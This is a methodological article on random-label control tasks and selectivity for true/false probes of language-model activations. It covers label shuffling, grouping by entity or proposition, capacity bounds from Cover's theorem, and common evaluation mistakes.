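# Random-label control tasks for true/false probes in language models

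## Truth probes, control tasks and selectivity

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a statement is true or false from a language model's activations as it processes the statement. These activations are vectors, typically with a few thousand entries, that the model produces at every layer for every token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). If a simple classifier can separate true statements from false ones using only these vectors, the model may have an internal marker of truth, which people could in principle check when its output is wrong or misleading. On simple factual statements, such probes often score well above 90%.

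A control task checks a probe's result by training the same kind of probe again on the same statements and activations, but with the true and false labels assigned at random. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. The method comes from research on grammar, where every word has its own label, and applying it to truth requires deciding exactly what to randomise.

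### Building a truth probe

Work on truth probes starts with a set of statements whose truth nobody disputes. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built one from the template "The city of [city] is in [country]", and later papers have reused it. For each city of more than 500,000 people, they wrote one true statement and one false one, drawing the false country with probability equal to its share among the true statements. China has many large cities, so if the false countries were drawn evenly from a list, a statement ending in "China" would usually be true, and a probe could score well by recognising the word.

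Next comes the choice of activation. Most truth-probe papers take the last token of the statement, because a language model processes text from left to right and only the last position can draw on the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark also tested the choice. They ran the model on two prompts that differed in one city, so that the final statement was true in one and false in the other. They then copied activations from the true run into the false run, one position and one layer at a time, and measured how far the model's answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Activations over the statement's last word and its full stop had a strong effect. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model they settled on layer 15, at the full stop. (Over the last word, the activations sometimes clustered by the word itself, with all the "China" statements together whether true or false.)

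The classifier is usually logistic regression. It has one weight for each entry of the activation $h$, plus a constant, and outputs a probability:

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to maximize the probability of the training statements' labels, and the probe classifies a statement as true whenever $p$ exceeds one half. A probe this simple seems to lose little accuracy. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of truth probe and found that two linear classifiers, logistic regression and the support vector machine, were more accurate than the others, which included a multi-layer network. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers of every model.

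Finally, the experimenter tests the probe on statements not used in training. Marks and Tegmark trained on a random 80% of a dataset and tested on the other 20%, or on a different dataset. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, split 1,594 city statements into 1,116 for training and 478 for testing. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 entries. Their probes at layer 4 and later layers classified the held-out statements almost perfectly.

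### Why high accuracy is ambiguous

High probe accuracy could mean that the model encodes truth, or that the probe learned the task from its training labels and the model supplied little more than a faithful record of the words. The usual definition of a truth probe does not help to choose between these explanations. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025), for example, assumes that the model already represents the feature in question, which is what people cite probe accuracy to establish.

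Hewitt and Liang (2019) described the general problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the input. Hewitt's blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, compares this to a camera, which nobody credits with classifying images just because a network trained on its photographs can. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), similarly distinguishes a property that is "encoded in" a representation from one that is only "computable from" it. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how a truth probe's readings change during a conversation, raises the same concern about its own probe.

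A truth probe can learn little geography by itself, since a thousand labelled sentences contain no information about the location of cities they don't mention. It can still memorise its training labels. Poulis and colleagues train a probe with 4,096 weights on 1,116 statements, so it can fit any labelling of those statements if their activations are linearly independent. Memorised labels help on the test set to the extent that test statements share something with training statements, such as a city or a city–country pair.

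*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows memorisation without a language model. Garg trained classifiers on counts of short runs of words and characters in Marks and Tegmark's statements. On held-out city statements, whose city–country pairs were new to the classifier, accuracy was 0.46, about chance. Garg then took a classifier trained on the city statements and tested it on their negated versions ("The city of Paris is not in France"), which repeat every pair with the opposite label. Accuracy fell to 0.35. Garg attributes the drop to memorised pairs, each of which now gave the wrong answer.

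Besides memorising labels, a probe can also score well by picking up a confound, a feature that merely correlates with truth in the statements tested. Poulis and colleagues applied their almost perfect probes from layers 4 to 10 to negated statements, and the AUROC fell to near 0. (If one pairs every true statement with every false one, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the true one gets the higher score, so 0.5 is chance.) These probes had picked up a feature that accompanies truth in plain statements and falsehood in negated ones, perhaps whether the city and the country belong together. Wording can also be a confound. Garg's wording-only classifier reached 0.99 on Marks and Tegmark's statements of the form "x is larger than y", so a probe accuracy of 0.97 there would be no evidence of anything inside the model, though the same accuracy on the city statements would be impressive.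 Hewitt and Liang designed their control to detect memorisation, and researchers disagree about whether random labels can reveal anything about confounds.

### Hewitt and Liang's control task

They used part-of-speech tagging, in which each word of a sentence gets one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. They distinguished word types from word tokens. "Cat" is one type, and every occurrence of "cat" in a text is a token of it.

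To build the control task, they draw one random tag $C(v)$ for each word type $v$ in the vocabulary. Every token of that type then carries that tag, whatever the sentence around it:

$$f_{\text{control}}(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \big(C(x_1), \dots, C(x_T)\big).$$

If "cat" is randomly assigned the tag for past-tense verbs, it keeps that tag in every sentence of the corpus. Each tag's probability of being assigned matches its frequency in the real data, so tags that are common there are also common among the random labels.

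Hewitt and Liang require a control task to have structure and randomness. Structure means that a token's label is a deterministic function of its type, which lets a probe apply labels it memorised in training to new sentences. Randomness means that each type's label is drawn independently, so the language model cannot have learned the mapping during its own training. A probe can therefore succeed only by identifying the word from its activation and recalling the label it saw for that word.

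There is a limit to how well this can work, because a probe cannot recall the label of a word it never met. If a share $s$ of the test tokens belong to types that also occur in the training set, and $c$ is chance accuracy, then perfect memorisation gives

$$\text{ceiling} = s + (1-s)\,c.$$

With 95% of test tokens familiar and chance at 10%, for instance, the ceiling would be 95.5%.

Selectivity has other meanings elsewhere in interpretability research, but for control tasks it is a plain subtraction:

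$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Hewitt and Liang applied this method to ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers above its word vectors, using sentences from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated English corpus. They also probed an untrained network of the same general kind, which had the word vectors but had learned nothing about context. The table gives percentages. The control accuracies for layer 2 and the untrained network are the published accuracies minus the published selectivities.

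| Activations | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 1 | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| ELMo layer 2 | One hidden layer | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| Untrained network | One hidden layer | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |

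On layer 1, the network with a hidden layer beats the linear probe by a tenth of a point on real tags and by more than 21 points on arbitrary ones. Its small advantage on the real task could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered real accuracy by only a tenth of a point, whereas dropout, the usual remedy for overfitting, slightly lowered selectivity. The linear probe also fits many of the arbitrary tags, getting 71.2% of them right.

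Earlier studies had found higher tagging accuracy on ELMo's first layer than on its second, and took this as evidence that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang reproduced the difference, 97.2 against 96.6 with a linear probe, but found that selectivity was higher on the second layer, 31.4 against 26.0. They attribute this to layer 1 being closer to the word vectors, which makes it easier for a probe to identify the word and use that as a clue to the tag. Hewitt adds in his post that the results do not confirm this explanation, and only reopen the question of which layer is better.

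The same comparison shows that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Selectivity can fall below zero when word identity is easier to decode than the real property. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), which still uses labels fixed by word type, found negative selectivity for two measures of sentence structure at every stage of training in two Pythia models. But selectivity rose steadily during training, so the negative values did not mean that the models were learning nothing about structure.

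### From words to whole statements

This construction works less well for truth than for parts of speech. A truth label belongs to a whole statement, which usually occurs only once in a dataset, whereas a common word occurs thousands of times. There are also two classes instead of 45, so chance is 50% when there are equal numbers of true and false statements. A truth probe with 97.2% accuracy on the real labels and 50% on the control would have a selectivity of 47.2 points, far above anything in the table, but possibly only because its statements never recur. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the field, Belinkov (2021) noted that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is "less clear" how to apply them to properties of sentences.

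The choice of unit strongly affects the control result. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu, Icard and colleagues, 2021) probed the language model BERT for logical relations between matching parts of two sentences, and gave each distinct pair of parts a fixed random label. Long phrases had so many possible pairs that control accuracy stayed near chance. Quantifiers and negation had only a handful, which the probe memorised easily, so selectivity was close to zero. In both cases, the number of distinct pairs determined control accuracy, regardless of what BERT represented.

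A concrete dataset shows what the options are for truth. Take 400 cities, and write four statements about each: its true country and one false country, each in two sentence templates. For Paris they might be:

- The city of Paris is in France. (true)
- Paris is a city in France. (true)
- The city of Paris is in Japan. (false)
- Paris is a city in Japan. (false)

That makes 1,600 statements, half of them true. A random split by statement, ignoring which city a statement is about, puts 80% (1,280) in the training set and 20% (320) in the test set. Each statement yields one activation of 4,096 dimensions, from its last token at a single layer. In this running example, four things could play the part of the word type:

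| Unit that gets one random label | Number of units | Statements per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 1,600 | 1 |
| Proposition, such as (Paris, France) | 800 | 2 |
| Entity, such as Paris | 400 | 4 |
| Template | 2 | 800 |

None of these is the obvious unit to assign random labels to. Each statement has a truth value but never recurs. Entities and templates recur, but each appears in both true and false statements. A proposition has a single truth value, though it recurs only because the example uses two templates.

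Researchers facing this difficulty can take three views of what the control is for. The first is that it tests whether the probe and its evaluation can produce a good score from meaningless labels. Each input can then get its own random label, which is how *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a control task. The second, closer to Hewitt and Liang, is that the control should measure how much a probe gains by recognising something it has seen before, so all statements that share an entity, a proposition or a template must share a random label. The third is that random labels test the wrong thing, for two reasons. One is that control accuracy may not come from the probe alone, as *Probing via Prompting* (Li et al., 2022) argued about word-level controls. The other is that a truth probe's more likely fault is a confound, such as the one *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes, in which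 another property agrees with truth on every training item.

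## Shuffling the label of each statement

In the simplest random-label control, researchers give each statement its own random label, train the same probe on these labels, and check that its accuracy on held-out statements falls to about 50%. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey, defines a control task this way. It credits the idea to Hewitt and Liang but drops their requirement that every occurrence of a word get the same label. It also lists control-task baselines first among its six standards for probing research. The survey has 27 authors, and newcomers may well learn the definition from it, though we can't tell from one survey how many researchers use the term this way.

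Shuffling the label of each statement works on any dataset, and each run requires only training a small classifier on stored activations. The experimenter does not have to guess whether a probe might memorise cities, propositions or templates. The main advantage is that the experimenter knows the expected accuracy in advance, which is 50% when every statement has its own random label and the classes are balanced. An average of 60% over many runs therefore means that something is wrong with the experiment, whereas 60% could be legitimate if statements about the same city shared a random label.

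### Running the control

In the running example, with 1,280 training statements and 320 test statements, the steps are:

1. Train and test the probe on the real labels, and note every choice that depended on them, such as the layer or the strength of the penalty on large weights.
2. Shuffle the training labels among the training statements, and the test labels among the test statements.
3. Make all those choices again using the shuffled labels, and train a new probe from scratch.
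4. Compare the new probe's predictions on the test statements with their shuffled labels.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh shuffles, and average the scores.

It is easy to leave out part of step 3. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training logistic probes that tries 100 penalty strengths at every layer and keeps the one with the best accuracy on a separate validation set. A control for this method would have to shuffle the validation labels as well as the training labels and repeat the search. If it reused the penalty chosen with the real labels, it would test the classifier but not the search.

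Step 5 matters because a single score is noisy. On 320 balanced test statements the standard deviation is 2.8 percentage points, so one shuffle can easily give 46% or 54%. Averaging 20 shuffles reduces the standard deviation to about 0.6 points. (The spread of the scores over many shuffles is the permutation null, from which one can compute a p-value.)

Instead of shuffling, one can flip a coin for each statement. Shuffling preserves the class balance exactly, so if 160 test statements were labeled "true" before, 160 still are afterwards. With coin flips, the number typically differs from 160 by about nine. This makes little difference when the classes are balanced. But if 70% of the statements are true, fair coins would make the control task balanced and hide how much a probe can gain by always answering "true". A coin that lands on "true" 70% of the time avoids this. Hewitt and Liang say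 the exact distribution of their random tags "isn't crucial", which is reasonable for 45 tags but not for two unbalanced classes.

Shuffling labels separately within the training and test sets is also better than shuffling them across the whole dataset. Shuffling all 1,600 labels together can leave the training set with too many "true" labels and the test set with too few. A probe that leans towards the more common training label will then score slightly below 50% on the test set.

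The test labels need shuffling as well as the training labels. Suppose an experimenter trains on shuffled labels but tests on the real ones, and the activations form two tight clusters, one for true statements and one for false. By chance, one cluster will contain slightly more "true" training labels than the other. A probe that cannot separate the members of a cluster will then label that whole cluster true and the other false. It will score close to 100% or close to 0% on the real test labels, depending on which cluster it labeled true. These scores average 50% over many runs, but any one of them could be badly misleading. The same probe scores near 50% every time on shuffled test labels.

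### Why the expected score is 50%

Let $z$ be the control label of a test statement, 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", and let $\hat y$ be the probe's prediction. The prediction depends on the training activations, the training labels, the test statement's activation and perhaps some random numbers used in training. None of these carries any information about $z$, so $\hat y$ and $z$ are independent. If $p$ is the probability that $z=1$ and $q$ the probability that $\hat y=1$, then

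$$\Pr(\hat y = z) = pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

When the classes are balanced, $p = \tfrac12$ and the right-hand side is $\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q) = \tfrac12$ for any $q$. This holds for every test statement, so it also holds for the average over the test set. The argument only needs each shuffled test label to be independent of the prediction, so it works even though the labels depend on one another.

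The proof does not depend on the kind of probe, the number of weights or the amount of training data, so a linear probe, a deep network and a lookup table containing every training statement all have an expected score of 50%.

### Faults that raise the score

The proof assumes that the test label has no influence on the prediction. The control is useful because common mistakes break this assumption.

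The bluntest mistake is to score the probe on rows it trained on. A probe that has fitted its training labels will then get close to 100% on random labels. Duplicate statements are harder to catch. Suppose 32 of the 320 test statements also appear word for word in the training set. Their activations at a given layer and token are identical to those of their copies, so a probe that fits its training labels perfectly will repeat the copies' labels. If the code draws a label for each row of the data file, the copies get unrelated labels and the expected score stays at 50%, even though memorisation may have helped on the real task. If the code draws one label for each distinct text, the copies agree, and the expected score rises to

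$$0.1 \times 100\% + 0.9 \times 50\% = 55\%.$$

The control therefore catches duplicates only if it assigns labels by text.

Test labels can also leak into the choice of features. For instance, an experimenter might use all 1,600 statements to pick the 50 activation entries that correlate best with the labels, and only then split the data into training and test sets. Even if all 4,096 entries were independent random noise, a probe on the chosen 50 would get roughly two thirds of the held-out random labels right. Shuffling exposes this mistake as long as the experimenter repeats the selection with the shuffled labels.

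Shuffling the labels does not expose a leak that happened earlier. Suppose the prompts accidentally contain the word "true" or "false" after each statement. The activations then encode the real labels, so the probe's accuracy on the real labels is close to 100%. Shuffling the labels of the stored activations still gives 50% accuracy, so this flawed experiment gets nearly the highest possible selectivity. To catch the leak, the experimenter would have to shuffle the labels before running the language model, so that the prompts contained the shuffled labels.

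Other evaluation mistakes can raise accuracy on random labels by a few percentage points. If an experimenter tests a probe at each of 32 layers and reports the best test score, random labels will give up to about 56% on 320 statements, or less if the layers tend to make the same predictions. Gao and colleagues avoid this by using validation data to choose the layer. Code that reports the higher of the accuracy and 100% minus the accuracy gives about 52%.

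Class imbalance can raise control accuracy above 50% even when the code is correct. If 70% of the labels are "true", a probe that always answers "true" gets 70% on the control. A probe that answers "true" for an arbitrary 70% of statements gets $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$. A flexible probe that fits every training label may therefore score lower than a heavily penalised one that has learned only which class is more common. On such data, 75% accuracy with the real labels is only five percentage points better than always answering "true".

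### What selectivity means under this control

Once the experimenter has fixed these faults and balanced the classes, the control accuracy is 50% in expectation, and so

$$\text{expected selectivity} = \text{real accuracy} - 50\%.$$

Ranking probes or layers by selectivity gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, apart from noise.

Shuffling the label of each statement removes what made selectivity informative for parts of speech. Selectivity separated Hewitt and Liang's linear probe from their probe with a hidden layer because the two differed in how well they could memorise a tag for each word. If every occurrence of a word had its own random tag, memorising those tags would not help with new occurrences, and both probes would fall to chance. Hewitt and Liang also found that training on 400 or 4,000 sentences instead of 39,832 could make part-of-speech probes more selective. They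 suggest that the real task takes fewer examples to learn than the arbitrary one. With a separate random label for every statement, no amount of training data would make the arbitrary task learnable.

If each input has its own random label, high selectivity doesn't imply that a probe succeeds because the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", although *Understanding AI from the Inside* interprets high selectivity that way. Under this control, even Garg's wording-only classifier, which used no language model, would have a selectivity of about 49 points on the "x is larger than y" statements.

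### Capacity and training accuracy

A truth probe's training accuracy on shuffled labels measures how much it can memorise, but its held-out accuracy on those labels does not. Zhang and colleagues (2017) used the same test on image classifiers in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They replaced the labels of a standard image dataset with random ones and found that ordinary networks could still fit the training set perfectly, while doing no better than chance on test images. These networks therefore had enough capacity to memorise their training data, so limited capacity could not explain why they generalised well with real labels.

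For a linear probe, a theorem published by Thomas Cover in 1965 says when a perfect fit is possible. Mehlig (2019), in *Artifical Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, states it as a probability. Take $N$ points in $m$ dimensions and label each by a fair coin. The probability that some flat surface through the origin has all the "true" points on one side and all the "false" points on the other is

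$$P(N,m) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N \le m,\\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{2^{N-1}} \displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \binom{N-1}{k} & \text{if } N > m. \end{cases}$$

The points must be in general position, meaning that no set of $m$ or fewer points is linearly dependent. A logistic probe also has a constant $b$, so its surface need not pass through the origin. The constant adds one to $m$, which is therefore the probe's total number of weights, including $b$.

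The formula comes from counting the labellings that a flat surface can produce. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues, 2024), which uses the theorem to study when a network layer loses information about its input, gives the count as $C(N,m) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$. For four points in a plane and a line that can be placed anywhere, $N=4$, $m=3$ and the count is 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, a line cannot produce the two labellings in which diagonally opposite corners match and neighbours differ.

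One can prove the count by adding a point at a time. Every labelling that was separable before the new point arrived remains separable with at least one label for that point. It remains separable with both labels if some separating surface passes exactly through the new point, since a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the surface through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are $C(N-1,m-1)$ such labellings, and

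$$C(N,m) = C(N-1,m) + C(N-1,m-1).$$

$P(N,m)$ is also the probability of getting at most $m-1$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin. It therefore equals one half when $N=2m$, and for large $m$ it changes quickly around that point. With 1,280 statements, the probability that a probe can perfectly fit random labels is 1.3% for 600 weights, 50% for 640 and 98.7% for 680. In the limit of large $m$, the probability drops from 1 to 0 as $N/m$ passes 2.

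The probe in the running example is far below this threshold. It has 4,096 weights and a constant but only 1,280 training statements, so it can fit every possible labelling of them. By Mehlig's calculation, a perfect fit would remain possible as randomly labelled statements were added, up to a total of about 8,200 on average. General position is a mild condition at most layers, but it fails at a typical model's input layer. The model has not yet mixed in any context there, so every full stop has the same vector, and a probe can't fit any labelling that distinguishes between statements.

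Now suppose the experimenter first reduces the activations to 50 dimensions, for example by keeping only the 50 directions in which they vary most. There are now about 25 statements per weight, and the probability of a perfect fit to random labels is below $10^{-290}$. The probe can still memorise a little. If it is fitted by least squares, a rough calculation gives its training accuracy on random labels as

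$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{N-m}}\right), \qquad m<N,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is because each statement's own label pulls its fitted value in the right direction by $m/N$ on average, while the other labels contribute noise. For 1,280 training statements this gives:

| Weights, with constant | Statements per weight | Probability of a perfect fit | Training accuracy on random labels | Expected held-out accuracy |
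|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,097 | 0.3 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 640 | 2 | 0.5 | about 84% | 50% |
| 51 | 25 | below $10^{-290}$ | about 58% | 50% |

Cover's theorem describes what a linear probe could fit, but a penalty on large weights may stop the probe from fitting it. Gao and colleagues explain that probes often need this penalty because logistic regression has no finite best solution when a surface separates the training labels perfectly. In that case, making the weights larger can always reduce the loss. To measure the capacity of the probe that produced the real result, the experimenter should therefore keep that probe's penalty when training it on shuffled labels. The held-out check instead needs a new search for the penalty, because the search itself might be at fault.

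Gao and colleagues also measured how often real training sets are linearly separable. At each of 28 layers of a model they don't name, they trained three linear support vector machines, each with a different very weak penalty, and counted the layer as separable if at least one made no training errors. The table shows their results for three sets of factual statements, next to the held-out accuracy of their own probe at its best layer in each of six models.

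| Dataset | Separable layers, out of 28 | Held-out accuracy, range over six models |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 26 | 98.8–99.9% |
| Common (general claims) | 24 | 71.6–74.6% |
| CounterFact (facts about people, places and things) | 22 | 80.0–90.9% |

These separability tests used the real labels, so they don't measure capacity directly. On the cities data, a perfect fit could come from an activation direction that distinguishes true statements from false ones. That explanation is much less convincing for the general claims, where a surface separated the training statements perfectly at 24 layers but the best held-out accuracy was only about 73%. Much of that training fit probably came from memorisation. A layer may have failed the test because it had too few dimensions for the number of statements, because the activations were not in general position, or because the algorithm stopped too early.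 Gao and colleagues saw enough convergence warnings to call the test a diagnostic and not a certificate. Repeating the test with shuffled labels would show how much of the separability was due to capacity alone.

A probe that can fit any labelling may still get none of its held-out accuracy from memorisation. Memorised labels improve held-out accuracy only where related statements tend to have the same label, and shuffling each statement's label separately removes that tendency.

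## Random labels for each entity, proposition or template

To measure memorisation, a control has to give related statements the same random label. Suppose the experimenter flips one coin for the claim that Paris is in France and uses the result to label two sentences that make it. A probe that memorised the label from one sentence can then apply it to the other, so its control accuracy can rise above 50%.

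Hewitt and Liang compared their control tasks with the randomly labelled images of Zhang and colleagues, and wrote that in their own tasks "randomness is applied at the type-level rather than at the example-level". They wanted labels with a strong structure unrelated to language, whereas the image labels had no structure.

Some later work cites Hewitt and Liang but drops the shared labels. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, gives each of 191 multiple-choice questions its own random answer from A to D. It attributes any above-chance control accuracy to the probe's capacity, and treats a selectivity of more than 25 points as evidence that the real result is not an artefact of the probe type. But with independent labels, a probe's expected held-out accuracy on this control is 25% whatever its capacity, so a probe that had memorised every training question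 would have passed just as easily.

### What grouped labels can catch

The clearest demonstrations come from medicine, where researchers often take many recordings from each person. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, studied classifiers that detect Parkinson's disease from smartphone data. They split the recordings at random, so the same people appeared in the training and test sets. Then they permuted the diagnoses by person, giving all of a person's recordings the same new label. On voice recordings from 22 people, the AUROCs on permuted diagnoses centred on 0.95, and the AUROC on the real diagnoses fell in the middle of them, so the classifier was mostly recognising voices. On a finger-tapping test, also with 22 people, the real AUROC was in the tail of the permuted ones, so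 that classifier had also learned something about the disease.

Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues (*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, 2021) recorded 1,600 reaching movements from 40 children, half of them autistic, and split the data by movement. Their classifier identified the autistic children's movements with 100% accuracy. When they permuted the diagnoses by child, accuracy stayed above 50% in every run, and the real score was not significantly better than the permuted ones (p = 0.17). When they kept all of each child's movements on the same side of the split, accuracy with the real diagnoses was 75%. If they had shuffled each movement's label separately, the control would have scored about 50%, giving the flawed result a selectivity of about 50 points.

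Control tasks can work for true/false sentences because researchers usually generate truth datasets from templates, so the same cities and claims can recur many times. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a control task for part-of-speech tagging but not for classifying news articles by topic, on the grounds that control tasks are defined for words. This is reasonable for news articles, which rarely repeat one another.

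Random labels can also be binary. *Probing for Understanding of English Verb Classes and Alternations* (2022) tests whether word vectors encode which verbs fit a given sentence pattern. Its control randomly labels each verb yes or no, keeping the proportion of yes labels the same as in the real data. As with cities or claims, this measures memorisation only if the same verb has examples in both the training and test sets.

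### Ceilings in the running example

The best possible classifier for one of Hewitt and Liang's control tasks needs no training at all, as *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out. It is a lookup table that returns the label a word had in the training set, and guesses the most common label for any other word. The same table gives the ceiling for a truth control. Chance is 50% when the labels are balanced, so if a share $s$ of the test statements belong to units that also occur in training,

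$$\text{ceiling} = s + \tfrac12(1-s).$$

**One label per city.** The experimenter flips a coin for each of the 400 cities and gives the result to all four of its statements. The table has no entry for a test statement's city only if the other three statements about that city are in the test set too. With 320 of the 1,600 statements in the test set, the probability of this is

$$\frac{319}{1599}\times\frac{318}{1598}\times\frac{317}{1597} \approx 0.008.$$

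So $s \approx 0.992$, and the ceiling is about 99.6%.

A separate coin flip sets the label for each of the 800 propositions. "The city of Paris is in France" and "Paris is a city in France" share a label, and the two statements that put Paris in Japan share another. Each test statement has only one paraphrase, which is in the training set with probability $1280/1599 \approx 0.80$, so the ceiling on test accuracy is about 90%.

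The two ceilings differ only because a city has more statements than a proposition. With $m$ statements per unit and a fifth of the data in the test set, $s \approx 1 - 0.2^{\,m-1}$. A third template would raise the proposition ceiling to about 98%, and a fourth to 99.6%. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a similar difference between two controls in a study of grammar, one with a random label for each word and the other with a random label for each pair of words. The paper describes the pair control as inherently harder because there are more pairs than words.

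If each template gets one random label, two templates allow only four labellings. Two of these give all 1,600 statements the same label, so a probe can score 100% while ignoring the activations. The other two give one label to statements worded like "The city of Paris is in France" and the other label to statements worded like "Paris is a city in France". A probe can score up to 100% on these too, and will probably come close, because a language model's activations differ between the two wordings. This defeats the purpose of random labels, because the probe is reading a feature that the model already encodes.

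Giving each template a random label makes more sense as a control when there are many templates. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses statements built from 37 factual relations, such as a person's record label or military branch, with one template for each. There are about 137 billion ways to assign binary labels to 37 templates, and very few of them will match a simple feature of the wording.

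A probe may score below any of these ceilings. To reach the proposition ceiling, a probe trained on one sentence about Paris and France must give the same answer for the other sentence, so the activations for the two sentences must have enough in common.

Grouping also makes the control noisier, because there are fewer independent labels. If the experimenter flips fair coins, the share of statements labelled "true" has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points with one coin per statement, 1.8 with one per proposition, 2.5 with one per city and 35 with one per template. Assigning "true" to exactly half of the units prevents that imbalance, but the scores still vary more from run to run than with one label per statement. The variation can be large when there are few units. In one test in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), a probe distinguished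 two forms of dementia from brain recordings averaged for each participant, with a score of 0.670. Permuting the diagnoses among participants gave a mean score of 0.517 with a standard deviation of 0.106, so the real score was not significantly better (p = 0.099).

### Choosing the unit

The right unit is one that a probe could memorise to raise its accuracy on the real labels. Words qualify in part-of-speech tagging because many words nearly always have the same tag. For truth, one can check each candidate unit without a language model by filling the lookup table with real labels instead of random ones. The table then returns the unit's more common label in the training set, or a random guess if there is a tie or no entry.

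| Unit | Ceiling on random labels | Accuracy of the lookup table on real labels |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 50% | about 50% |
| Proposition | 90% | 90% |
| City | 99.6% | about 16% |
| Template | 100% | about 50% |

Of the three, only the proposition passes. Its two statements are either both true or both false, so a table of memorised propositions gets 90% of the real test labels right without representing truth. A truth probe with 90% accuracy on this dataset might also have only memorised propositions.

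Each city has as many true statements as false ones, so remembering the city can't help, and the table scores far below chance. If a true statement about Paris is in the test set, the remaining Paris statements are one true and two false, so the training labels for Paris tend to be mostly false. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) found this effect in a trained probe. Its examples came in pairs of near-copies with opposite labels, and a random split often put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. Held-out accuracy at one layer was 24%, compared with 56% when both members were kept in the same set.

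Choosing the city as the unit can therefore make a good probe look bad. Suppose a probe gets 97% on the real labels and 95% on random labels for each city, so its selectivity is only two points. The 95% shows that the probe can identify cities and remember a label for each, but the memorised labels could not have contributed to the 97%. It would be wrong to conclude from the low selectivity that memorisation explains nearly all of the probe's accuracy on the real statements.

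Chaibub Neto and colleagues put a similar limit on their own method, which they say is not directly applicable when the same person has several labels, for example because the disease was mild at one recording and severe at another. Cities have the same problem, because one city can appear in both true and false propositions. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* raises a related objection to Hewitt and Liang's control, which gives each word a single tag even though a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, so the control task lacks the ambiguity of the real one. This objection applies to random labels for each city, but not to random labels for each proposition in the running example, because each proposition there already has only one truth value.

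Each proposition occurs only once in Marks and Tegmark's city statements, which use a single template. This is also true in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, where each subject has one true and one false statement in the same template. For example, Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army in one statement and in the United States Marine Corps in the other. In these datasets, giving each proposition a random label is the same as giving each statement its own, so the expected control accuracy is 50%. That is the correct result for propositions, because memorising them could not have raised the accuracy on the real labels either.

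Negation also makes the proposition unsuitable, because it lets the same content recur with the opposite truth value. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses the template "The city of [city] is (not) located in [country]" and includes each city–country pair in both forms. A probe that memorized a pair's label from one form would get the other form wrong. An experimenter could treat the two forms as separate units, but each unit would recur only if the dataset had several wordings of it.

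The country would be the right choice for the city statements if Marks and Tegmark had not matched the false countries to the true ones. An experimenter should therefore run the lookup table on every recurring part of the statements, not only the subjects.

### Controls that preserve some of the real pattern

Assigning a random label to each unit tests how well a probe can memorise an arbitrary rule about that unit, but not how much remembering the unit could help it predict the real labels. For instance, if 60% of the statements about a country are true, remembering the country helps only slightly with the real labels, but the country predicts the label perfectly when one coin flip sets the label for all its statements. An experimenter can measure how much remembering the unit helps with the real labels more directly by shuffling those labels within each unit.

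Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used both kinds of control on a binary label. They ran a model on the same question with chain-of-thought reasoning, in which it writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and with an instruction to answer directly. They copied the activation at each token of the reasoning into the direct run at the last position of the prompt, and labelled that activation a success if the model now answered correctly. Across 25 tasks, an average of 17% of the activations succeeded for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 28% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

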